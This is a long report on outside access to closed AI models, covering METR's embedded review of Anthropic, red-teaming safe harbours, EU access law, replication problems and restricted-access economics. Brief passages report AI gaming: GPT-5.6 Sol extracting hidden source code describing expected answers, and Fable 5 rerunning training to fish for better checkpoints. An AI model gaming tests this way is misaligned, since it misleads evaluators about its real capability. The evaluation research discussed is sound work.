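Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used its position to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

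Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

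Redactions had mattered much less in an earlier review. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. It judged that publishing those passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. The difference is probably due to the subject. A company can describe its safeguards without revealing how it trains its models, but rivals would want evidence of how fast its research is moving.

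The arrangement still provides real oversight. People who don't work for Anthropic saw its internal data, questioned its staff and published a conclusion that the company could not block. They also reported things Anthropic might have preferred to leave out, such as its decision midway through to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

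This work is not open science, because nobody else can repeat it. Another group would need the redacted evidence and an invitation from Anthropic to collect its own. Even other METR staff may be unable to check a colleague's results, because the confidentiality rules METR (2026) described in February let only the researchers assigned to an evaluation see what a nonpublic model writes. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

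Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners get their authority from the law and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bank examiners also apply settled accounting rules, while Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

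The risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this problem before METR's report appeared, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. It has no agreed methods, and researchers cannot develop any if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. If she is right, METR's work can still be useful, but trusted insiders are a poor substitute for public evidence while the methods are in dispute.

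Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without any company involvement, were all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

### A safe harbour for outside testing

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to offer two safe harbours, or promises not to punish outsiders who test their models in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws, and under the technical one it would not close their accounts.

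The second promise may matter more in practice. Lawsuits are rare and expensive, but a company can close an account in seconds, and the researcher then loses access to the model and possibly the record of past experiments. Longpre and colleagues did not think the companies' own access programmes solved this, because a company that selects its researchers can favour those it expects to be friendly.

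Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed the practical arrangements that such promises would need: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with broad scope at each company, and a central body to pass reports on to every developer affected. A central body would be useful because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's.

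Security teams have a good reason to resist the technical safe harbour. When someone tries to get instructions for a nerve agent, the company can't immediately tell whether they are a researcher or a terrorist, and either may have a university email address. If the company must leave accounts open until it is sure, attackers have more time. Supporters can reply that the company may still block each dangerous answer and suspend an account while it investigates, as long as it quickly restores access for honest researchers. That is a sensible compromise, but it makes the safe harbour a promise about appeals. Researchers would get no new tier of access, and the classifiers would stay on.

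### Vetting by an independent body

Longpre and colleagues also suggested in 2024 that companies could let trusted third parties, such as universities, decide which researchers get protected accounts. A fuller version would have a public body apply published criteria to every company's models and hear appeals. Britain already has a similar system for statistics, in which the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers and their projects to analyse unpublished government data in secure settings.

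This would remove a conflict of interest, since the companies would no longer choose their own critics. It would also save effort, because a virologist could pass one review instead of three. Researchers in fields without any trusted-access programme, such as those who train language models at universities, would have somewhere to apply. RUSI argues for shared standards on similar grounds, asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have when they are denied access.

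Companies can fairly object that the body would make the decision while they bore the consequences. If it admitted someone who used Mythos to attack a hospital, the victims would blame Anthropic. The company would therefore want a veto, which would again let it decide which researchers get access. The body could limit this problem by taking on part of the legal liability and giving the company a fixed period to object with reasons. It could do little if a government overruled it on the basis of classified information.

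Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes. The proposal would cover people who audit the company, a much smaller group than the scientists who want to use or study its models.

### A right of access on the pattern of Article 40

Both of those proposals leave companies free to refuse everyone. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act removes that freedom for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding and can keep the data secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures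 that platforms take against them. Researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to hand over the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Its request must include an alternative, and the regulator decides. The law, not the company being studied, therefore sets the rules on eligibility, purpose, publication and appeal.

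A similar right for AI could let vetted researchers demand token probabilities, a fixed version of a model or supervised access to activations. But a model can do more damage than a data set. A file of old posts may embarrass people, while a model can write an exploit, so wrongly forcing a company to lower a model's safeguards would be a much worse mistake than wrongly forcing it to share data. This is a strong argument against a right to models with their safeguards off, but a much weaker one against a right to token probabilities or to a version that stays the same for a year, because these would give an attacker little.

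Such a right might also be slow and difficult to enforce. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Few frontier models stay at the frontier that long. An EU regulator could also order an American company to give a French researcher access while the Commerce Department ordered it to deny access to foreigners.

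### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU already has a weaker instrument that applies directly to AI models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

In the chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to them after release. This access would be considerably broader than what customers get and would include the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if it has any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The promise does not cover models that are no riskier than ones already assessed as safe enough.

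The signatories also promise something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. They will not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators respect conditions such as not disrupting the service and not misusing personal data. They will not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission. They also may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

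But the promise covers only people who assess systemic risks, so a linguist who wants the written reasoning to study grammar has no claim under it. Developers publish the criteria for evaluators but choose among the applicants themselves, and the code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate. RUSI complains that the code also calls for "appropriate access" without defining the term, which leaves it open to dispute whether evaluators should get anything deeper than the versions it names, such as activations.

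The limit on delays might not have helped METR's readers either, because it applies to findings from tests of a model, and the evidence Anthropic removed was largely internal information about its research.

The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers. The office can demand documents and evaluate models, or appoint independent experts to evaluate them. An academic might therefore get access to a closed model as one of these experts, but to study a question the office had chosen. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

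## Replication when the model is closed, changed or withdrawn

A group with permission to use a closed model can run an experiment on it, but other people then have to check the result, perhaps years later and without the first group's contacts. They may find that the company has withdrawn or changed the model, that they are not allowed to use it, or that another model now answers some of the experiment's questions.

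### Reproducing a result and replicating it

Scientists in different fields use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different, sometimes contradictory ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study of the same question that uses its own data.

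Researchers who have the original data and code should generally be able to reproduce a computation. A failed replication is harder to interpret because it may reveal a mistake, but it can also lead to a discovery if some difference between the two studies affected the results.

If a political scientist uses a closed model to sort 50,000 speeches by tone and publishes the labels and the analysis code, anyone can reproduce the statistics without the model. Reproducing the labels is harder, and may not be possible even with the same version of the model and the same hidden instructions. Michaelov and colleagues note that the APIs of closed models do not offer fully deterministic output, and that companies rarely disclose the hardware and software details that can also change an answer. But because the study's claim is about politicians rather than the model, another team can replicate it with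 different speeches and a different model, or with students who read the speeches.

If a study measures how often one model gives false medical advice, other researchers can check the scoring from published transcripts, but to replicate the study they have to put new questions to the same model. Testing GPT-6 would not replicate a finding about GPT-4. Psychologists can replicate an experiment on new volunteers because the original claim was about people in general. Similarly, if a claim is about language models in general, a different model provides a useful test, and losing the original matters less.

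### Models that companies withdraw

The best-known withdrawal was of Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had offered through its API since 2021. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI told users that it would end support three days later. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that week that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Readers would no longer be able to rerun those experiments, and researchers with papers under review would be unable to run extra tests that reviewers requested.

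OpenAI advised users to switch to its newer chat models. This was reasonable for programmers, but researchers checking a finding about Codex needed Codex itself. They also needed it for comparison with some of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which had been made by training a version of Codex further, to see what the extra training had changed.

After complaints, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers through its access programme. This let some projects continue, but anyone who wanted to check a published result about Codex now had to apply to OpenAI for access.

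Companies have since become more careful about retiring models. In its documentation, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is enough time to finish a set of experiments, but peer review often takes longer. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. When it retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its app, and to API customers on request.

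Preserved weights make later replication possible, but outsiders still depend on Anthropic to run the model. Replication would also require the company to preserve the hidden instructions and filters used with the model. Michaelov and colleagues want companies to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give assurances that they are doing so. In March 2026 they knew of no company that did all this.

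Notice periods also protected no one when the export directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 in June 2026. A group halfway through a study of the model had to wait weeks.

### Changes under one name

A company can also change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

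The prompts told the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 usually did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about four, because it skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked the models to count "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

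Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not capability. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often. Companies regularly fine-tune models afterwards, which can bring out or suppress an ability. A model that stops doing something in response to a particular prompt may therefore still be able to do it.

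Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. In the first version of the paper, all the numbers were prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would get a perfect score. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. In their view, neither version was actually checking whether the numbers were prime.

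Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still did well. The two groups probably disagreed because they had chosen different numbers. Most composite numbers have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to spot, but Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with any factor below 30. The March version may have identified the easy composites and defaulted to "prime" for the rest. Neither group's results show that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

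The distinction between a model's abilities and its responses to particular prompts doesn't help much with replication. Someone who repeats a study uses its original prompts, and if the model now responds to them differently, the result will differ too. A new prompt might bring the ability back, but using it would change the experiment.

Drift is often much smaller than this. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT on questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals. Most of the performance shifts it reported were below 5%, according to Chen and colleagues. Such shifts could still matter to a study that depends on a difference of two or three points between models.

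Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of OpenAI's models because the API offered them under separate labels. At the time, however, OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months, and both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available. Others can still reproduce the study's statistics from the published prompts, answers and analysis code, but nobody outside OpenAI can put a new question to those versions of GPT-3.5.

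### Tests that only some groups can run

Sometimes the model still exists, but most researchers cannot use the version they would need to replicate a result. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning.

METR found that Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's measurement of Sol's capabilities therefore depended heavily on how it detected cheating and scored the affected attempts.

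Another group might reasonably want to use different scoring rules. Once OpenAI sold the model more widely, that group could test the public version, but it would lack the raw reasoning and the version without safeguards. If the two groups' results then disagreed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their scoring rules or their access.

METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR disclosed at the top of the page. Readers cannot independently check what the post left out, though the approval requirement is not evidence that OpenAI changed the findings.

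Some comparisons are possible only for the developer. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal software blog, Anthropic reported a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The two models have the same weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. To confirm the figure, an outsider would need access to both models and would have to verify that no safeguards were affecting Mythos.

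### Scores that come from two models

A filter that sends flagged requests to a weaker model can make a test measure both models at once. If p is the share of questions that the fallback model answers, then:

observed score = (1 − p) × full model's score + p × fallback model's score

Suppose the full model scores 78, the fallback model scores 40, and the filter sends 20% of the questions to the fallback model. The observed score is 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 40 = 70.4. A reader who thinks the full model answered every question will underestimate its score by 7.6 points.

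The score can also change when both models stay the same. If the company adjusts its filter to flag only 5% of the questions, the observed score rises to 0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 40 = 76.1. A researcher who tests the service before and after the adjustment might wrongly report that the model improved. Anthropic, for example, has reduced the number of harmless biology questions that Fable's classifiers flagged.

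The formula is exact only if each model's score refers to the questions it answered. This matters because filters do not choose questions at random. In the example, an evaluator who knows which answers came from the fallback model can work out that the full model scored 78 on the other 80% of the test, but has no evidence of how it would have done on the flagged questions. The full model might have got all of those wrong or all of them right, so its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 62.4 to 82.4.

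Outside testers met this problem as soon as Anthropic released Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and published a blended score. Another company, Vals AI, published two sets of results. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and in the other, each refusal counted as a failure.

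Allowing fallback hardly changed Fable's overall score on the Vals Index, which was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with fallback, the second-best result of any model, and 55.56% without, which put it in 94th place. The difference, about 38% of the test, is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable's place. Neither score shows how well Fable itself would have answered those questions.

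Testers who used Agents' Last Exam, which sets long practical tasks, tried to separate the two models' results. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, the pass rate on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus was 17.6%, and the overall rate was 22.0%. The testers also reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. If 35% of tasks had been diverted to Opus, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so the testers probably counted refusals and diverted tasks differently. Claude Code recorded each switch of model in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators who kept only the answers could not have separated the models.

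Users can also mistake a change in the filters for a change in the model. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export directive, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. paddo reports that an outside testing group took a day to find that the weights were the same but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Disclosure would solve part of the problem. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* suggests that AI companies pledge not to make hidden changes to a model's answers and prominently describe any conditional changes. It also suggests "system specs" covering the behaviour of the whole service as well as the model, and that third parties should eventually verify such promises. For replication, the most useful information is simply which model produced each answer.

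### Epoch AI's test of Fable 5

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test in which filters could have mattered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method of post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen the paper.

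Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gains after Epoch adjusted for the extra time it took, and even that improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

In their account of the design and results, Owen and Bye do not say whether Anthropic's filters flagged any of Fable's requests or whether an Opus model answered some of them. Inventing a training method is clearly AI research, but post-training is not among the examples Anthropic gives of work the filter covers. So it is unclear whether the test measured Fable alone.

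Filters are probably not the main reason for the result. The visible safeguard that replaced Anthropic's hidden one would have left refusals or changes of model in the records. Sol, which had no Anthropic filter, also did badly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of familiarity with the SDPO paper but still failed to match its result.

Fable 5 has also done well at other model-training tasks, so a general block is unlikely. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning program with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible, Fable improved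 on a starting program in ways that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. That difference would be hard to explain if Opus 4.8 had been answering in Fable's place. But these tasks were easier than inventing a new method, and neither result rules out fallbacks in Epoch's test.

Replicating Epoch's test will become harder as models are replaced. The test requires a model that was not trained on the answer, and newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Other researchers could replicate the general approach by testing newer models on a more recent discovery, but they would need access to Fable 5 to check the finding about that model.

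### Results that outsiders can check without the model

Some results do not depend on continued access to the model that produced them. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, remained open in late November.

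OpenAI's proof is in a form that lets a computer check that every step follows by fixed rules from stated axioms and earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians and physicists think it means, because a computer can correctly verify a theorem about the wrong thing. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

Anyone with the proof and the checking program can therefore verify the theorem, even if OpenAI never lets them use the model, but they cannot verify how the model found the proof, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. The program also cannot check whether earlier work was properly credited. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

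AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code. Biologists could use it through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and the molecules they could study. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest because readers could not properly test the paper's claims or build on the program.

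The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in detail, including pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps but can't be run. Much of the training data was also public, since structural biologists have shared protein structures for decades. Several groups began to build their own versions. The company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with its training code, in November. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code that month and let academics apply for the weights.

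The rebuilt models reached similar accuracy on many tasks, which is good evidence that the published method worked. This was replication rather than reproduction, because the new models had different weights and could make different predictions about the same protein. Biologists also spent months rebuilding something that already existed. Rebuilding a frontier language model would be much harder, because developers disclose far less about these models and training one costs far more.

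Outsiders cannot check the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

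*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, from the news site The Record (2026), reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms now in use. US officials had briefed the agency. Its confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency has the necessary expertise and does not sell AI models. But other cryptographers have to trust its judgement, because they cannot check for errors it may have missed or work out how widely the attack applies.

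A secret finding can be partly checked. If an attack can recover secret keys, outside cryptographers could challenge the companies to recover a test key, then verify the answer. The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their written findings now, so that people could later confirm the text was unchanged. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing, but it would prove only that the document existed. A successful test would be far stronger evidence, but it would also reveal to attackers which algorithm to study.

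### Whether a closed model needs a justification

When research does depend on a particular model, some scientists think the researcher should have to justify choosing a closed one. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) take this position in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Under this rule, a model's convenience or popularity would not be enough to justify the choice.

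In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, Spirling (2023) asked how another group could replicate a study if it did not know whether the model would have the same training data or still be supported. He also objected on ethical grounds that companies do not disclose their training texts, which may include private messages, or writing by children who could not legally consent to its use.

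*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) urges psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report model use. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Anna Rogers proposed that reviewers in language processing should not require comparisons with models that are not open and reasonably reproducible. According to Michaelov and colleagues, ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major conferences in that field, gives similar guidance, telling reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

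A better model can still be worth some loss of reproducibility. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) discusses the merits of proprietary models for social science as well as their limits. The most important potential merit is accuracy. Suppose the political scientist checks a random sample of speeches by hand and finds that a closed model labels 94% correctly and the best open model 86%. Over 50,000 speeches, that is about 3,000 errors compared with 7,000. The closed model's result may be more useful than one everyone can reproduce, even if others can only partly check it, especially if the open model's mistakes favour one party.

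Other sciences accept this trade-off. Few physicists could build another Large Hadron Collider to check a discovery made there, so they rely on two large detectors, run by separate teams, that look for the same particles. Physicists, however, know how their detectors work and can publish their calibrations, while users of a closed model cannot inspect it. The political scientist can still do something similar by publishing the closed model's labels and the hand-checked sample, then repeating the analysis with an open model. If both models support the same conclusion, losing the closed one later does little damage. If they disagree, readers can examine the speeches that caused the disagreement.

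A requirement to justify the choice is compatible with this reply, since higher accuracy on a checked sample is a justification. It would burden small projects more, because testing two models might take longer than the study itself. The reply is much weaker when the model is what researchers are studying. Even if a closed model is more capable than an open one, claims about why it behaves as it does are no easier to test. The best justification in such cases is the one Michaelov and colleagues accept for research on commercial products, that the question is about the product itself. Researchers should then record the version and the dates, save every answer and expect that part of their study may never be repeated.

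## What restricted access does to the pace and direction of science

Restricting access to AI models can slow researchers down, reduce the number of people working on a subject, and narrow the range of questions they ask. Suppose 100 groups are using a model to look for antibiotics and 90 of them lose it. If all 90 carry on with a weaker model, the work slows. If 30 of them give up, fewer people are looking for antibiotics. And if the ten groups that kept the model all pursue the same promising family of drugs, other families may go unstudied, even if the number of papers stays the same.

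Economists have measured how the pace and direction of research in other sciences changed when researchers suddenly gained or lost access to something they needed. For AI models, most of the evidence is about how much faster people with access can work.

### Evidence from mice, genes and satellite images

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two important technologies for engineering laboratory mice. One produced mice prone to cancer, and the other let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont limited how academics could share the mice and wanted a stake in any commercial discoveries. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements that made these mice cheaper and easier for academics to use.

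*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used a method called difference-in-differences to compare research that built on mice covered by the agreements with research that built on other engineered mice. Suppose that citations to papers about the first group of mice rose from 10 a year to 14, while citations to papers about the second group rose from 10 to 12. Citations in the first group would probably have risen by two without the agreements, so the estimated effect of the agreements is the other two. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

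Follow-on research increased significantly, mostly because researchers explored more diverse paths. The published version of the paper adds that new researchers entered the field. It also reports that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which addresses the objection that weaker property rights discourage people from making new tools.

In their 2011 paper *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines and send them to any qualified scientist. Important materials are more likely to end up in these centres, so simply comparing citations would exaggerate the centres' effect. Furman and Stern therefore looked at materials that moved to a large American centre because another collection could no longer keep them. Citations to the papers that had introduced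 these materials rose by more than half after the move. Part of the increase may be due to trust, since resource centres also check that materials are correctly labelled.

The best evidence about who benefits from access comes from Landsat, a series of American satellites that photograph the Earth. In the early 1990s a single image could cost thousands of dollars, but since 2008 the images have been free for anyone to download. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, published in 2020, Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan matched about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 places. As prices and sharing restrictions fell, the quantity and quality of research rose. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained the most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce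 new topics.

### Two studies of genes with different answers

Two studies of the human genome appear to conflict on whether restrictions hinder research. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. The public project posted its data for anyone to use. Celera sold access to its data under contracts that barred customers from passing it on. Its control over a gene's data lasted at most two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene.

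In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The difference was still visible in 2009, several years after the restrictions ended. Scientists may have started on other genes while Celera's were hard to use, then kept building on what they had learned.

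In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams studied patents on human genes in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* They found that patented genes had seemed more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them with other genes would be misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes an application's outcome partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research and development.

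The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of restriction worked differently. A patent application has to disclose the gene sequence, so any scientist could read it. University scientists often ignored patents, and patent owners rarely sued them. Celera controlled the data itself, so scientists who did not accept its terms could not look up the sequence. Rights that are rarely enforced may therefore hinder research much less than control over the material researchers need.

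### Where the comparison with AI models holds

A closed AI model resembles Celera's database more than a patented gene, because the company can block requests on its own servers instead of having to find and sue anyone who breaks its rules. The result for patents is therefore weak evidence that restrictions on AI are harmless.

In the mouse and satellite studies, cheaper access also brought in new people who studied different things. Restricting access could keep such people out without slowing well-connected researchers, so a company that asks its existing partners whether they are making progress could miss most of the damage.

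The sizes of these effects can't be applied directly to AI, mainly because researchers have more substitutes for an AI model than for a gene sequence. A chemist whose request Fable refuses may get a useful answer from a rival company's model or an open-weight one. Restrictions on AI are also often partial. Celera controlled the whole sequence of a gene, while Fable's filters leave most of its abilities available. But a general-purpose model helps with work in many fields, so even a small effect in each could add up.

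The finding that openness did not reduce the supply of new mice may not apply to AI models either. Academics often make mice for their own experiments and publish papers about them, so they have reasons to continue even if the mice earn them nothing. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs to recover the money. But selling wider access can bring in revenue, so this need is a much better argument against requiring companies to publish their weights than against letting more people pay to use the models.

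In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski applies the argument about diversity to AI, warning of a "permissioned frontier" in which a few companies decide who can work with the best systems and which research paths are acceptable. The essay offers no measurements. But Konwinski also thinks that having fewer resources could push open research groups towards designs and safety methods that the large companies overlook. If so, researchers without access might do more varied work than they would with it.

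Wide access to one model could also narrow the range of research if the model gives everyone similar suggestions. The historical studies offer little evidence on this because they examined resources such as satellite images, which do not generate research suggestions.

### How much faster insiders work

How much insiders gain from their early, unfiltered access depends on how much the models speed up research. Estimates of the speedup in AI research at Anthropic range from about 1.5 to 4 times, but they measure different things.

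The highest figure comes from a March 2026 company survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the median employee reported producing four times as much as without AI, according to the METR researcher Kwa (2026). Such self-reports are unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools then, so the error is probably smaller now. But people may also count work that has little value. In a later METR (2026) survey, AI users reported a median gain of 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR (2026) also questioned another survey of Anthropic's staff because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

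In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the true gain in serial labour was about 1.55 times, meaning that AI helped as much as if every employee worked 1.55 times as fast. For research engineering alone, Greenblatt guesses 1.75. Greenblatt has low confidence in both numbers but believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

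Kwa instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa uses a standard economic formula:

gain in a researcher's output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer programs than people do, and because researchers now ask for software they would never have bothered to write. Kwa adds that some colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions.

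In June 2026 Anthropic judged that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's overall AI progress. AI helped mostly with engineering, with less improvement in research judgement. One reason for Anthropic's conclusion was that Mythos 5 scored about as far above the long-term trend in the abilities of Anthropic's models as Mythos Preview had. If AI had started a self-reinforcing acceleration, the newer model should have been further above the trend.

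A company can make slower progress than its researchers' productivity would suggest, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt:

gain in overall progress = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (gain in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. They would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Large individual gains are therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding, though the staff's figure of 4 would imply slightly more than a doubling under this formula. Greenblatt's estimate for the same case in the Redwood post is lower, at 1.75 times.

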